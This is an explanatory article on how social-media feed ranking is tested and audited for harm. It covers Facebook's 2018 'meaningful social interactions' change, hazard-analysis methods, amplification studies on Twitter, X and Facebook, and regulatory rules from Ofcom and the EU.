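| **Old score** | | | **160** | **115** |
| **New score** | | | **370** | **765** |

The mocking list moves from second place to first, and comments supply 78 per cent of its new score. If strangers do all the interacting, the closeness multiplier cuts both scores to 30 per cent of their value and leaves the order unchanged. It would put the rescue video back in first place, by 370 to 230, if the video came from a friend and only strangers were arguing about the list. But once someone reshares the list and their own friends argue about it, those comments count in full.

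### What Facebook's researchers found

By the company's main measures, the change worked. Metz cites a November 2019 internal note that found MSI had been "beneficial for most metrics" throughout 2018, including daily users and revenue. According to Hagey and Horwitz, tests in August 2018 showed that the change had slowed the decline in comments. One memo also found that users considered content from close connections more meaningful.

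In surveys during the summer of 2018, many users said the quality of their feeds had declined. That autumn, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed complained that Facebook was rewarding its most divisive posts. He cited a list of things white people say, which had drawn 16,000 comments, many of them from people arguing about race. A Facebook researcher then found that links to BuzzFeed and 13 other popular publishers and sites got more clicks when the comments beneath them were more negative. Other researchers noted that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts.

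In April 2019, an internal Facebook report described what European political parties had told the company. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had increased the negative share of its posts from 50 to 80 per cent. Spanish parties said that harsh attacks on opponents brought the most engagement. Some European parties said they had changed their policy positions to do better on the platform.

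This evidence has weaknesses. BuzzFeed depended on traffic from Facebook, political parties have an interest in blaming others for their own negative campaigns, and the Polish figure is one team's estimate. The link between negative comments and clicks is a correlation. Outside data are mixed. Nieman Lab's *One year in, Facebook's big algorithm change* (2019) describes a study by the tracking company NewsWhip in which articles on divisive topics gained ground after the change. But *Trends in the Diffusion of Misinformation on Social Media* (2018) found that Facebook users' interactions with a set of fake-news sites fell by more than half between the months after the 2016 election and July 2018. That decline began before the ranking change and is weak evidence about hostile posts from ordinary publishers and parties.

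Facebook denied that the change had caused wider social division. A spokesperson told Fox Business, in *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*, that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed, and that engaging with friends and family was better for people than the alternative. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that Facebook created political hostility, but the narrower claim in the internal memos was that the ranking rewarded hostile posts and that publishers and parties had noticed.

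### The fixes

In April 2019, a data scientist suggested that Facebook reduce the spread of "deep reshares", posts that reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original author. Researchers later proposed changing a part of the formula called downstream MSI, which raised a post's rank if the system predicted that people further along the chain of reshares would comment on it or share it. In early tests, weakening this part for civic and health topics reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020.

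The team also wanted to extend it to other topics. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing this, but Facebook "wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." So Facebook was judging a proposed safety measure by its effect on the score that had caused the concern. If hostile posts attract many comments, any effective limit on them is likely to lower MSI.

Facebook also cut the value of the angry reaction, first to 1.5 points and then to zero, in a change it planned for October 2020. If all 15 reactions to the mocking list were angry and the other weights stayed the same, the two cuts together would lower its score only from 765 to 690. In August 2021 the company said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political posts.

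### How platforms test a ranking change

A platform usually begins with offline replay, in which engineers use the new formula to re-rank posts from records of past sessions and compare the results. Replay takes few resources and puts no user at risk. It can show that the mocking list would move to the top of someone's feed, but not how that person would react, because the records contain only reactions to what the old formula displayed.

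An A/B test collects the missing user reactions by trying the change on perhaps 1 per cent of users. A Facebook spokeswoman told CNN that the company ran three A/B tests of MSI before launch, each with the scale set at various strengths. Metz does not report how long the tests lasted or what they measured.

Most A/B tests have a target metric, which the team hopes to improve, and several guardrail metrics, which must not get worse by more than a set amount. For MSI, the target would be interactions and a guardrail might be users' satisfaction with their feeds. Facebook could already measure satisfaction. *Using Qualitative Feedback to Show Relevant Stories* (Zhang and Chen, 2016) describes a panel of over a thousand people who rated their feeds every day, and daily surveys of tens of thousands more.

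Guardrails based on surveys are easy to pass by accident because few people answer. Suppose each group in a test has 100,000 users, but only 2,000 in each answer a survey, and about 60 per cent of them are satisfied. The 95 per cent margin of error on the difference between the groups is

1.96 × √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 2,000) = 3.0 percentage points

A real two-point fall in satisfaction would usually not be statistically significant, and a careless team would report no change. It is safer to launch only if the confidence interval excludes any fall larger than the team would accept. The platform would need about 74,000 answers per group to narrow the margin of error to half a point.

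If the test goes well, the platform releases the change in stages, for example to 5, 25 and then 100 per cent of users, and watches for sudden problems. It may also keep a small random group on the old ranking for months or years. This holdout can reveal effects that build up slowly, such as users tiring of a feed they enjoyed for the first two weeks.

### Why a short test can pass a harmful change

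A test on 1 per cent of users gives publishers almost no reason to change what they post, since 99 per cent of their audience still has the old ranking. After launch, the new ranking determines how many people they reach. Suppose that half of all political posts are hostile, and that the old ranking treated all posts equally but the new one gives a hostile post 1.2 times as many views as a non-hostile one. Suppose also that parties adapt after launch until 80 per cent of their posts are hostile, the share the Polish party said it had reached.

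| | Hostile share of posts | Hostile share of views, old ranking | Hostile share of views, new ranking | Measured difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test on 1% of users | 50% | 50% | 54.5% | 4.5 points |
| After launch, with a 1% holdout | 80% | 80% | 82.8% | 2.8 points |

The full effect of the launch is a rise from 50 to 82.8 per cent, or about 33 points. The A/B test detects only 4.5 of those points. The holdout underestimates the effect even more, however long it runs, because its members choose from the same posts as everyone else, and the parties have already changed those posts.

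Users also affect one another across the test groups. If someone with the new ranking reshares an angry post, friends with the old ranking may see it and join the argument. Call the effect of a user's own ranking d, and the effect of having all of one's friends on the new ranking s. If a share q of everyone's friends have the new ranking, the outcomes change as follows:

treatment group: d + q × s

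control group: q × s

The measured difference is d, but a full launch changes the outcome by d + s. Platforms can reduce this problem by assigning whole clusters of friends to the same ranking, so that most of a user's contacts share the user's group. These tests are less precise because they compare a few thousand clusters instead of millions of people.

Other harms take longer to appear than the test lasts. A person's trust in their neighbours is unlikely to change measurably in two weeks, and even three months may be too short. *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, reports that in three-month experiments during the 2020 US election, changes to feeds altered what people saw without notably shifting their political attitudes.

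Detecting a change in a rare harm requires a very large test. Suppose one user in 10,000 receives a serious threat during the test period and the new ranking raises that rate by a tenth. The platform would need about 16 million users in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Most services, unlike Facebook, have too few users for such a test.

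Finally, a test can detect only what someone has decided to measure. An A/B test compares measurements of the users in two groups, so its results would not normally include the share of a Polish party's posts that attack its opponents. Facebook learned about that share when its researchers talked to the parties.

### Looking for failures one component at a time

Engineers in older industries analyse how a system could go wrong before they build it, as well as testing it. One common method is Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA), which engineers have used on the space shuttle and on American nuclear power plants. The team lists a system's components and the ways each could fail. It then scores every failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number. The team addresses the failures with the highest numbers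 first.

*From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) describes the detection score as rising with the likelihood of detection, which would give the highest priority to the failures that are easiest to notice. The table below instead follows standard practice, which gives a 10 to a failure that is nearly impossible to detect. The analysis and scores here are invented.

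| Component | Failure mode | Effect | Severity | Likelihood | Detection | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment predictor | Inaccurate in a language with little data | Dull posts rank high | 3 | 5 | 3 | 45 |
| Closeness multiplier | Treats strangers as friends | Public arguments count in full | 5 | 3 | 5 | 75 |
| Comment filter | Counts copied spam as significant | Spammers reach more people | 5 | 6 | 4 | 120 |
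| False-news classifier | Misses a false health claim | Users follow dangerous advice | 8 | 5 | 7 | 280 |

A table like this would be useful to Facebook, and the false-news classifier is a sensible first priority. But even if engineers fixed all four failures, so that the system predicted comments accurately, recognised friends correctly and ignored spam, the mocking list would still outrank the rescue video. A team could add a row for "the formula rewards hostility", but the method wouldn't lead them to it, because the formula does what its designers specified.

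### Looking for unsafe control

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the engineers Nancy Leveson and John Thomas developed, works backward from the harm. It assumes that accidents can happen even when no component fails. The usual example is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. Investigators concluded that the software had probably registered the jolt of the legs unfolding as contact with the ground and shut down the engines too early. The sensors had detected a real movement, and the software had followed its specification.

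The first step is to list the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. For the 2018 change, one loss might be that people suffer harassment or violence. A hazard is that the feed shows an author's hostile posts to more people than the author's other posts.

The second step is to draw the control structure, which shows who controls what and what information they get back. At Facebook, managers set goals for the ranking team, the team set the weights, and the ranking system ordered the posts. Users responded with comments and publishers with new posts. The team received detailed figures on comments and daily users. It learned much less about what publishers were doing, mainly from occasional complaints and interviews.

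*Concrete Safety for ML Problems* (Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues, 2023) gives a checklist for the third step. For each control action, analysts consider whether it would be hazardous to perform it, omit it, perform it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or do too much or too little of it. The hazardous cases are called unsafe control actions. The fourth step is to work out loss scenarios, which explain why someone would take such an action and how it would lead to harm. The table applies both steps to what is known about Facebook.

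| Type | Unsafe control action | Loss scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Performed | The team gives 30 points to any comment of five or more words | Arguments produce many comments, so hostile posts spread and publishers make more of them |
| Omitted | Managers do not extend the limit on downstream MSI to other topics | They judge the limit by its effect on MSI, which hostile posts increase |
| Too late | The team limits downstream MSI for civic posts in spring 2020 | Parties had already reported changing their posts a year earlier |
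| Too little | The team stops counting angry reactions but still counts angry comments | A hostile post keeps most of its score |

In the first scenario, every component works as designed. The predictor correctly predicts an argument in the comments, the ranking system puts the post near the top, and users argue. The party's staff notice which posts do well and write more of them. The ranking team sees comments rising and concludes that people are having more meaningful conversations. The fault is in the feedback, because the comment count rises whether friends comfort each other or strangers trade insults.

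Each scenario leads to a safety requirement. Facebook could have sampled the posts of major parties and publishers in each country every month, and agreed in advance to reduce the weight on comments if the share of hostile posts rose by more than a set amount. A second requirement might be that someone whose performance targets do not depend on engagement can block a launch.

Jatho and colleagues found a similar gap when they applied STPA to software that scores American patients on their risk of misusing prescription drugs. The stated goal was to prevent addiction and overdoses, but the score was designed to reduce the diversion of drugs to illegal or unintended uses. They concluded that reducing diversion could have the opposite effect and lead to deaths. They had no access to the software and worked from manuals, legal documents and earlier research, which suggests that outsiders could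 usefully analyze a feed.

### Do platforms use these methods?

In the summer of 2022, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues interviewed 30 people who worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning at six companies. Eleven were researchers, nine were analysts or advisers, eight were managers and two were engineers. The interviewer explained each method in about five minutes, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA, and then discussed it with the participant for ten minutes.

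The participants agreed strongly that both methods would bring structure to work that was often improvised. Many liked that STPA begins with the people affected and what they stand to lose. They also expected it to be hard to decide where a system ends, and one researcher said it was very difficult to get people to write down a model of an entire machine-learning system. A product manager thought companies would have to "hire an entirely new type of person". Several said that product teams are rewarded for launching things, and that the people who assess risks often cannot make anyone act on the results.

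These are first impressions from practitioners with no training in safety engineering, most of whom the researchers found through their own networks. The practitioners found the methods attractive but thought their employers were not ready for them. The interviews are not evidence that either method finds more hazards than a good discussion would. An earlier study by Martelaro and colleagues, with eight participants, reached the more pessimistic conclusion that existing hazard analysis tools could not readily support machine learning.

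Platforms show little sign of applying such methods to their feeds. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) found only a handful of uses of STPA on AI systems of any kind. It added three more, on a warning system for infections in premature babies, an automatic insulin pump and image generators. Google's reliability engineers have described using STPA on the company's computing infrastructure, where the main concern is outages. No large platform appears to have published an FMEA or STPA of its recommender system.

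### Would anyone have seen it coming?

An STPA of the 2018 change is easy to write now that its effects are known. One written in December 2017 might have listed a hundred unsafe control actions, and rewarding hostility might not have stood out among them. Jatho and colleagues warn that long lists of hazards are easy to generate, and that the quality of an STPA depends heavily on the experts who take part. Both of their case studies were of systems already in use.

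There is some evidence that Facebook could have foreseen that pages would provoke anger to get comments. Mosseri's announcement in January 2018 promised that Facebook would continue to demote "engagement bait", posts that goad people into commenting. The company therefore knew that pages would chase comments once comments counted for more in ranking. Analysts working through the control structure would have had good reason to ask how else pages could get comments, and provoking anger is a fairly obvious answer.

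A fairer test of the method would be to analyse many ranking changes before launch, record the predictions and check them a year later. The record would have to include false alarms, since a method that flags every launch is no use. It would also help to have a second team analyse the same changes without the method, for comparison.

Better prediction would have solved only part of Facebook's problem. By the spring of 2019, its researchers had described the incentive in detail, and a year later the company was still unwilling to adopt a broad fix if it reduced MSI. A hazard analysis can record such a decision and who made it, but it can't make a company adopt the fix.

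### What regulators now expect

Britain has the most specific rules on testing feeds. In February 2025, the regulator Ofcom issued its *Illegal content codes of practice for user-to-user services*, which include a measure on "safety metrics" in tests of recommender systems. The measure applies to services that already run live tests and have a medium or high risk of at least two of nine kinds of illegal harm, such as terrorism, hate and encouraging suicide. During each test, the provider should record how many items it identified as illegal after complaints, how often users saw each one and how many different users saw it, or use equivalent metrics. It should also keep a log of the variants, their results and the decision about which to launch, and staff should consult it when they plan later changes.

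Such a log would make it harder for a company to forget or ignore what earlier tests showed. But the measure does not require providers to run tests or choose the safer variant, and it relies on complaints, which are a poor guide to what users see. If a test found 50 illegal items in the control group and 60 in the treatment group, the difference could easily be chance. Pinterest's method of sampling views would not depend on complaints and might qualify as equivalent.

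The measure would have done little about the 2018 change. It covers illegal content, and harsh attacks on a political opponent are usually legal. It also covers only incremental adjustments. A change on the scale of MSI would probably count as a significant change to the service, for which the Online Safety Act requires a new risk assessment beforehand. The children's charity 5Rights Foundation objected in *Holes not fixed* that even the largest and riskiest companies do not always have to include product test results in those assessments.

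The codes are not strictly binding either. The UK government's *EM to Draft Amendments Illegal Content Codes*, an explanatory memorandum, describes them as recommended measures. A provider that follows them counts as complying with the Act, but it may choose another way to comply.

Ofcom has since become more demanding about children's safety. Its *Online safety industry bulletin March 2026* (2026), under the heading "An end to product testing on children", told large platforms to notify Ofcom that they had assessed the risks of significant updates before releasing them. In November, Ofcom's *Online Safety* (2026) set out further measures, including a recommendation that certain providers remove illegal content from children's recommended feeds. These measures still have to go through Parliament. The EU's Digital Services Act does not specify any metrics for tests of recommender systems.

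The Knight-Georgetown Institute, an American research centre, recommended long-term holdouts in its 2025 report *Better Feeds*. These would be clearly better than two-week tests at detecting harms that build up slowly in individual users. To detect changes in what publishers post, a platform would also have to release a new ranking in some countries several months before others, and compare what parties and publishers post in each. Facebook nearly had such a comparison. By September 2018 it was using a different mix of MSI and video in 11 countries, but it had chosen them for commercial reasons, after finding that MSI was reducing its daily users in India. If it had chosen the countries at random and sampled the political posts in each, it might have learned about the Polish party's new tone without waiting for the party to mention it.

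## How amplification was measured on Twitter and X

Facebook's researchers suspected that the 2018 ranking gave hostile posts more exposure. Amplification puts a number on that suspicion. It is how much more exposure content gets under a ranking system than under a stated baseline:

amplification = exposure under the ranking / exposure under the baseline − 1

If a group of posts gets 150 views under the ranking and 100 under the baseline, its amplification is 50 per cent. A negative figure means the ranking reduces exposure.

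The answer depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose 12 of every 100 posts in someone's feed are hostile. The baseline figures here are invented.

| Baseline | Hostile posts per 100 | Amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed of followed accounts | 8 | +50% |
| Random selection from all posts on the platform | 4 | +200% |
| Last year's ranking | 15 | −20% |

A campaign group could report that the ranking triples exposure to hostile posts while the company replies that it has cut exposure by a fifth, and both could be right if they used different baselines. A comparison with a random selection also includes the effect of which accounts the user follows, and those accounts may be more hostile than the platform as a whole.

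Most studies use a chronological feed as the baseline, which lists posts from followed accounts with the newest first. It is simple and many platforms have offered it, but it isn't neutral. An account that posts 40 times a day takes up 40 times as much of the feed as one that posts once. The user may also have found many of the followed accounts through the ranking system's earlier suggestions, and authors may have adapted their posts to the ranking, as the Polish party told Facebook it had. The baseline then includes some of the ranking's influence, so the comparison doesn't measure all of it.

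The result also depends on whether researchers measure the share or the number of hostile posts a user sees, because ranked feeds tend to keep people on the platform for longer. Suppose a user views 1,000 posts a week in a ranked feed, of which 5 per cent are hostile, but would view 700 in a chronological feed, of which 6 per cent are hostile. Ranking lowers the hostile share by 17 per cent but raises the number of hostile posts from 42 to 50, or by 19 per cent. In a 2023 study of mildly abusive posts on Twitter, Jack Bandy and Tomo Lazovich found that ranking lowered the share of such posts but raised the number users saw.

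### Twitter's own control group

When Twitter introduced its ranked feed in 2016, it kept a random 1 per cent of users on the chronological feed. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) compared this group, which had nearly two million daily active accounts, with a random 4 per cent of users who had the ranked feed. Most of the researchers worked for Twitter.

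They counted a tweet as seen if at least half of it stayed on the screen for half a second. Their measure of exposure was the number of people who saw at least one tweet from a given group of authors that day. Because the ranked sample was four times as large, the formula was

amplification = (people reached in ranked group + 1) / (4 × people reached in control group + 4) − 1

The added 1 and 4 avoid division by zero. If a party reached 7,999 people in the ranked group and 999 in the control group, its amplification would be 8,000 / 4,000 − 1, or 100 per cent.

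The team applied this to 3,634 accounts of national legislators in seven countries, from April to August 2020. Ranking increased the reach of all the major parties, in some cases by more than 200 per cent. One likely reason is that a ranked feed can include tweets from politicians the user doesn't follow. In six countries, the main right-wing party gained significantly more than the main left-wing one. The largest gaps were in Canada (167 per cent for the Conservatives and 43 per cent for the Liberals) and Britain (176 per cent for the Conservatives and 112 per cent for Labour). Far-left and far-right parties generally gained less than moderate ones.

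But when the team calculated amplification for each politician separately, they found no significant association with party. Some politicians reached 400 per cent more people than they would have in a chronological feed, while others reached fewer. The two results are compatible because the party figure counts each person once, however many of the party's politicians that person sees. In this invented example, each party has two politicians.

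| | Party A, chronological | Party A, ranked | Party B, chronological | Party B, ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People each politician reaches | 100 | 200 | 100 | 200 |
| People who see both politicians | 80 | 40 | 20 | 130 |
| People the party reaches | 120 | 360 | 180 | 270 |

All four politicians have an amplification of 100 per cent, but Party A has 200 per cent and Party B 50 per cent. The finding about right-wing parties therefore concerns how many different people a party reaches. It does not mean that the system favoured a typical right-wing politician over a typical left-wing one.

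The results for American news depended on which company's ratings were used to classify the outlets. With ratings from AllSides, the algorithm amplified partisan outlets more than centrist ones, and right-wing outlets marginally more than left-wing ones. With ratings from Ad Fontes Media, the main difference was that the algorithm amplified left-wing outlets less than the rest.

Random assignment on this scale is strong evidence that the ranked feed changed the parties' reach, but it does not explain why. Huszár and colleagues expect their figures to be too low, since people in the control group still saw what users with ranked feeds had retweeted. Twitter also kept personalising the control group's search results and account suggestions. The team had also planned to study abuse and misinformation, but put politics first because better outside data were available. The study therefore has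 no estimates for the kinds of content that most concern safety regulators.

### What users say they want

A ranking system might show people more angry posts simply because those people like them. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. They recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed, and the team fetched the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then rated all these tweets in random order.

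The table gives the difference between the two feeds in standard deviations, a measure of how widely ratings of the chronological tweets varied.

| Outcome | Ranked compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Author's anger, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Author's anger, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility toward a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the opposing side | −0.17 |
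| Reader wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

The last row shows that participants preferred the political tweets they would have seen in chronological order to the ones the system chose. This is evidence that the system did not merely give people what they wanted.

The team then built a third feed from the ten tweets that each person most wanted to see. It was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's ranking. But nearly all the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. Breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility greatly reduced hostile content without adding more tweets from the reader's own side. The team had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of them selected by Twitter's ranking, so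 a platform with millions of candidates might get different results.

The participants were younger than Twitter users in general and more often Democrats. They also had to consider tweets they might normally have scrolled past, and the ratings capture only their immediate reactions.

### Moving hostile posts up and down

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tested whether hostile posts change how people feel over several days. Their browser extension intercepted the feed on X and used a language model to score each political post on eight attitudes, including partisan animosity, social distrust and support for undemocratic practices. Posts that expressed at least four counted as hostile. Scimex's *Tweaking the feed on X can change our political polarisation* compares the extension to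 an ad blocker and notes that it works without the platform's permission.

In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans completed one of two ten-day experiments. Participants saw their normal feed for the first three days. A browser extension then moved hostile posts far down the feed for the treatment group in one experiment and inserted extra hostile posts for the treatment group in the other. Each experiment also had a control group with an unaltered feed.

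| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Change in exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth toward the opposing party, 0 to 100 | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.2 to 4.1 | −4.8 to −0.2 |
| Anger while using the feed, 0 to 100 | −5.1 | +5.1 |

The team equates the changes in warmth with about three years of rising polarization in the United States, but both confidence intervals come close to zero, so the true effects could be much smaller. The team found no significant effect on emotions in the survey after the experiment and did not follow participants after that.

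Piccardi and colleagues suggest that platforms could demote hostile posts with little effect on engagement, because none of the differences they measured was statistically significant. However, participants who saw more hostile posts reshared 1.07 per cent of posts, compared with 0.52 per cent in the control group. Because the study could not distinguish this doubling from chance, it doesn't show that demotion would leave engagement unchanged.

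The experiment also doesn't show that X's ranking makes people more hostile. Its baseline was X's existing feed, in which about a tenth of posts were hostile, and the team did not compare that feed with a chronological one.

### Switching X's ranking on and off

For *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned American X users to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. They ran the study without X's involvement, and 4,965 people completed it. Some participants also ran an extension that saved the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds.

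| Type of post | Share of chronological feed | Share of ranked feed | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% | +17% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% | +3% |
| By political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% | +27% |
| By news outlets | 26.7% | 11.3% | −58% |
| By entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% | +22% |

These percentages are not comparable with Twitter's figures for parties, which count people reached instead of shares of a feed.

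Before the experiment, 24 per cent of participants had been using the chronological feed. Those who switched to the ranked feed became more conservative on current issues than those who stayed. For example, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president. An index of all such questions moved by 0.12 standard deviations. For people who switched from the ranked feed to the chronological one, the index moved by 0.02, which was not significant. Neither switch had a detectable effect on party loyalty or on hostility between the parties.

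The likely explanation is that people who switched to the ranked feed began to follow conservative activists. At the end of the study, about 24 per cent of the posts in a chronological feed would have come from conservative accounts for these people, compared with 15 per cent for people who had never switched. Someone who turns the ranking off after years of use still follows the accounts it helped them find.

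The amount of amplification measured depends on the baseline. Suppose that 28 per cent of posts in a user's ranked feed come from conservative accounts. Amplification is 17 per cent if the baseline is the user's current chronological feed, where the share is 24 per cent. It is 87 per cent if the baseline is the feed the user would have had without any exposure to the ranking, where the share is 15 per cent.

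The estimated effects of switching on the algorithmic feed come from 1,206 people, and the data on followed accounts come from fewer than half of them. These people had chosen a chronological feed, so they may differ from other users in ways the team could not measure. About 85 per cent of all participants said they had mostly or always kept to their assigned feed. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024), another experiment on X, prevented participants from switching feeds by using software that showed them only their assigned timeline.

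### Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election

The largest experiments on feeds and attitudes, which academics ran with Meta during the 2020 US election, found almost no political effect. In one of them, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), researchers moved a sample of users to a chronological feed for three months. Their press release, in Scimex's *Facebook and Instagram 'echo chambers' may not be driving our political polarisation*, gives the changes in what people saw. The right-hand column below shows these changes converted into amplification by Facebook's ranking.

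| Content on Facebook | Change after moving to chronological feed | Amplification by the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| From untrustworthy sources | +68.8% | −41% |
| Political | +15.2% | −13% |
| Uncivil | −43% | +75% |

The same ranking reduced exposure to unreliable sources but increased exposure to insults. On Instagram, the chronological feed did not reduce uncivil posts. Neither platform's chronological feed significantly changed polarization or other key attitudes.

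In an experiment with 23,377 people, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues reduced the share of content from politically like-minded sources from 54 to 36 per cent and found no measurable effect on eight attitudes (*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, 2023). They could confidently rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more.

These results conflict less with the studies of X than they first appear to. Gauthier and colleagues also found no effect when they switched the ranking off, and the effect of switching it on was about as large as the smallest effect Nyhan and colleagues could rule out. Piccardi and colleagues did find a change in hostility, but they targeted hostile posts directly. The leaders of the 2020 project said that three months may have been too short, or that people may have had many other sources of information.

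### The dispute over emergency changes

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, objected that Facebook's ranking had changed during the experiment. Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to limit misinformation around the election, and Guess and colleagues did not report them. Using a separate dataset from Meta, the critics found that untrustworthy news fell by about 24 per cent as a share of news views after election day. They argued that the emergency measures could explain a considerable part of the ranking's apparent advantage.

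Guess and colleagues had acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might have given different results. Their comparison is still valid for the months they studied, because both groups used Facebook at the same time. The objection applies to conclusions about Facebook's ordinary ranking.

The experiment ran for 91 days, 51 of them from election day onward. If the emergency changes reduced untrustworthy content by 24 per cent on those 51 days and did not affect the chronological feed, a rough calculation suggests that the ordinary ranking would have shown about 32 per cent less of it than the chronological feed, instead of 41 per cent less. Even if the reduction applied on all 91 days, the ordinary ranking would still have shown 22 per cent less.

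The 24 per cent figure is also uncertain, because it comes from comparing the periods before and after the election, when much else was changing. The two teams also defined untrustworthy content differently. But Bagchi and colleagues are right about the wider problem, which is that Meta could change the ranking without telling the public exactly what it had changed or when, while the researchers had published their plans in advance.

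### What each method can establish

| Method | Good evidence for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment run with the platform | Effects of the real ranking on very large groups | The company controls the data and can change the ranking |
| Browser extension | Effects of a different feed on real people, without the company's consent | Small groups of volunteers, usually on desktop computers |
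| Data donated by users | What particular people see | Volunteers may be unusual, and the data alone do not establish causes |
| Sock puppets | How the system responds to a precise pattern of behaviour | No real person, so no attitudes or harm to measure |

Donated data are more informative when researchers compare them with a baseline. Paul Bouchaud and colleagues did this for Twitter in 2023 and, according to Milli and colleagues, found more emotional tweets in the ranked feed than in the chronological one.

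Sock puppets are automated test accounts. An auditor might create two that behave identically except that one lingers on dieting videos. If the auditor repeats the test enough times to rule out chance, any remaining difference between the two feeds is the system's response. The test cannot show how many real people behave like the one that lingers, and a carelessly designed puppet may not behave like any real person. Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *ARTAI* that such audits are hard to scale up, and they propose simulating large numbers of users instead. A simulation has the same weakness, since its results depend on how the designers assume people behave.

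Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues addressed part of this problem in a 2024 study of YouTube that used "counterfactual bots". Each bot first watched the videos that a real person had watched, so that YouTube would tailor its recommendations to that person. One bot then continued with the person's actual choices, while others picked from YouTube's recommendations by a fixed rule. Suppose 40 per cent of the videos the person went on to watch were highly partisan, compared with 25 per cent of those the rule-following bots watched. The extra 15 percentage points would reflect the person's own choices, because YouTube started with the same viewing history in both cases.

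On average, the bots that relied on recommendations watched less partisan material than the real users, and the gap was widest for the heaviest consumers. This is good evidence that YouTube's recommendations were not the main reason the heaviest consumers watched so much partisan material. But the histories that trained the bots could include videos that YouTube had recommended earlier, so the study cannot show how the users acquired their tastes. It also doesn't show whether other platforms lead some users to increasingly extreme material.

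### Exposure and harm

These studies show that ranking has large effects on what people see. They also show that "algorithms amplify harmful content" is too broad a claim. Ranking increased angry tweets on Twitter and uncivil posts on Facebook, but reduced content from untrustworthy sources on Facebook, at least in late 2020.

The evidence about harm is much weaker. A two-degree fall in warmth toward the other party is at most an early sign of harm. A shift toward conservative views is not in itself a harm, although a platform owner's power to cause such a shift could be a risk to elections. None of these experiments measured threats, self-harm or violence. Like prevalence figures, their averages could also miss severe effects on a few people.

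### What researchers can now demand

Outside research became harder as platforms withdrew data. Bagchi and colleagues note that X and Reddit restricted access, and that the Facebook dataset they used had not been updated since 2022.

In the EU, Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives researchers two legal routes to data from very large platforms. Under the first, qualified researchers, including those at non-profit organisations, can ask a platform for publicly accessible data, such as posts and their view counts. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X 120 million euros, partly for obstructing this access.

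The second route, for internal data, opened in October 2025, when the Commission's detailed rules took effect. Researchers apply to a national regulator, which checks that they belong to a research organisation, are independent of commercial interests and can protect the data. The research must concern systemic risks in the EU or the measures platforms take against them. If the regulator approves, it orders the platform to provide the data. The platform can ask for changes if it does not have the data, or if access would seriously endanger security or trade secrets.

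The rules give records of what individual users saw and A/B test results as examples of data that researchers can request. A European team could therefore ask X for the results of any long-running comparison like Twitter's control group. But Article 40 does not require a platform to run a new experiment. If X has not kept a chronological control group, researchers who want to compare the two feeds will still have to recruit volunteers and ask them to switch.

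## How TikTok assessed the risks of its For You feed

Outsiders can also learn about a feed from the published versions of the yearly risk assessments that the Digital Services Act requires. TikTok's 2025 assessment covers the hazard of a feed showing too many permitted videos about the same thing, which prevalence cannot measure.

### How permitted videos become a hazard

In its announcement of 6 November 2026, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the European Commission says that the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it the feed recommends. The Commission considers this harmful when the content concerns, for example, sadness, isolation or body image. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that officials gave "what I eat in a day" videos as an example of content that becomes damaging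 through repetition.

A simple model shows how quickly a feed can narrow. Let x be the share of a user's feed that is about sadness. The user watches these videos twice as long as others, and each day the system gives every topic a share of the feed equal to its share of the previous day's watch time:

tomorrow's share = 2x / (2x + 1 − x)

If x starts at 1 per cent, it reaches 24 per cent after five days and 56 per cent after seven, even though the user never likes or searches for a video. TikTok's real system uses many more signals, so these figures are only an illustration. But Amnesty International's *TikTok Fails to Address Risks to Children and Young People's Mental Health* (2025) describes a similar drift toward depressive content in test accounts posing as 13-year-olds.

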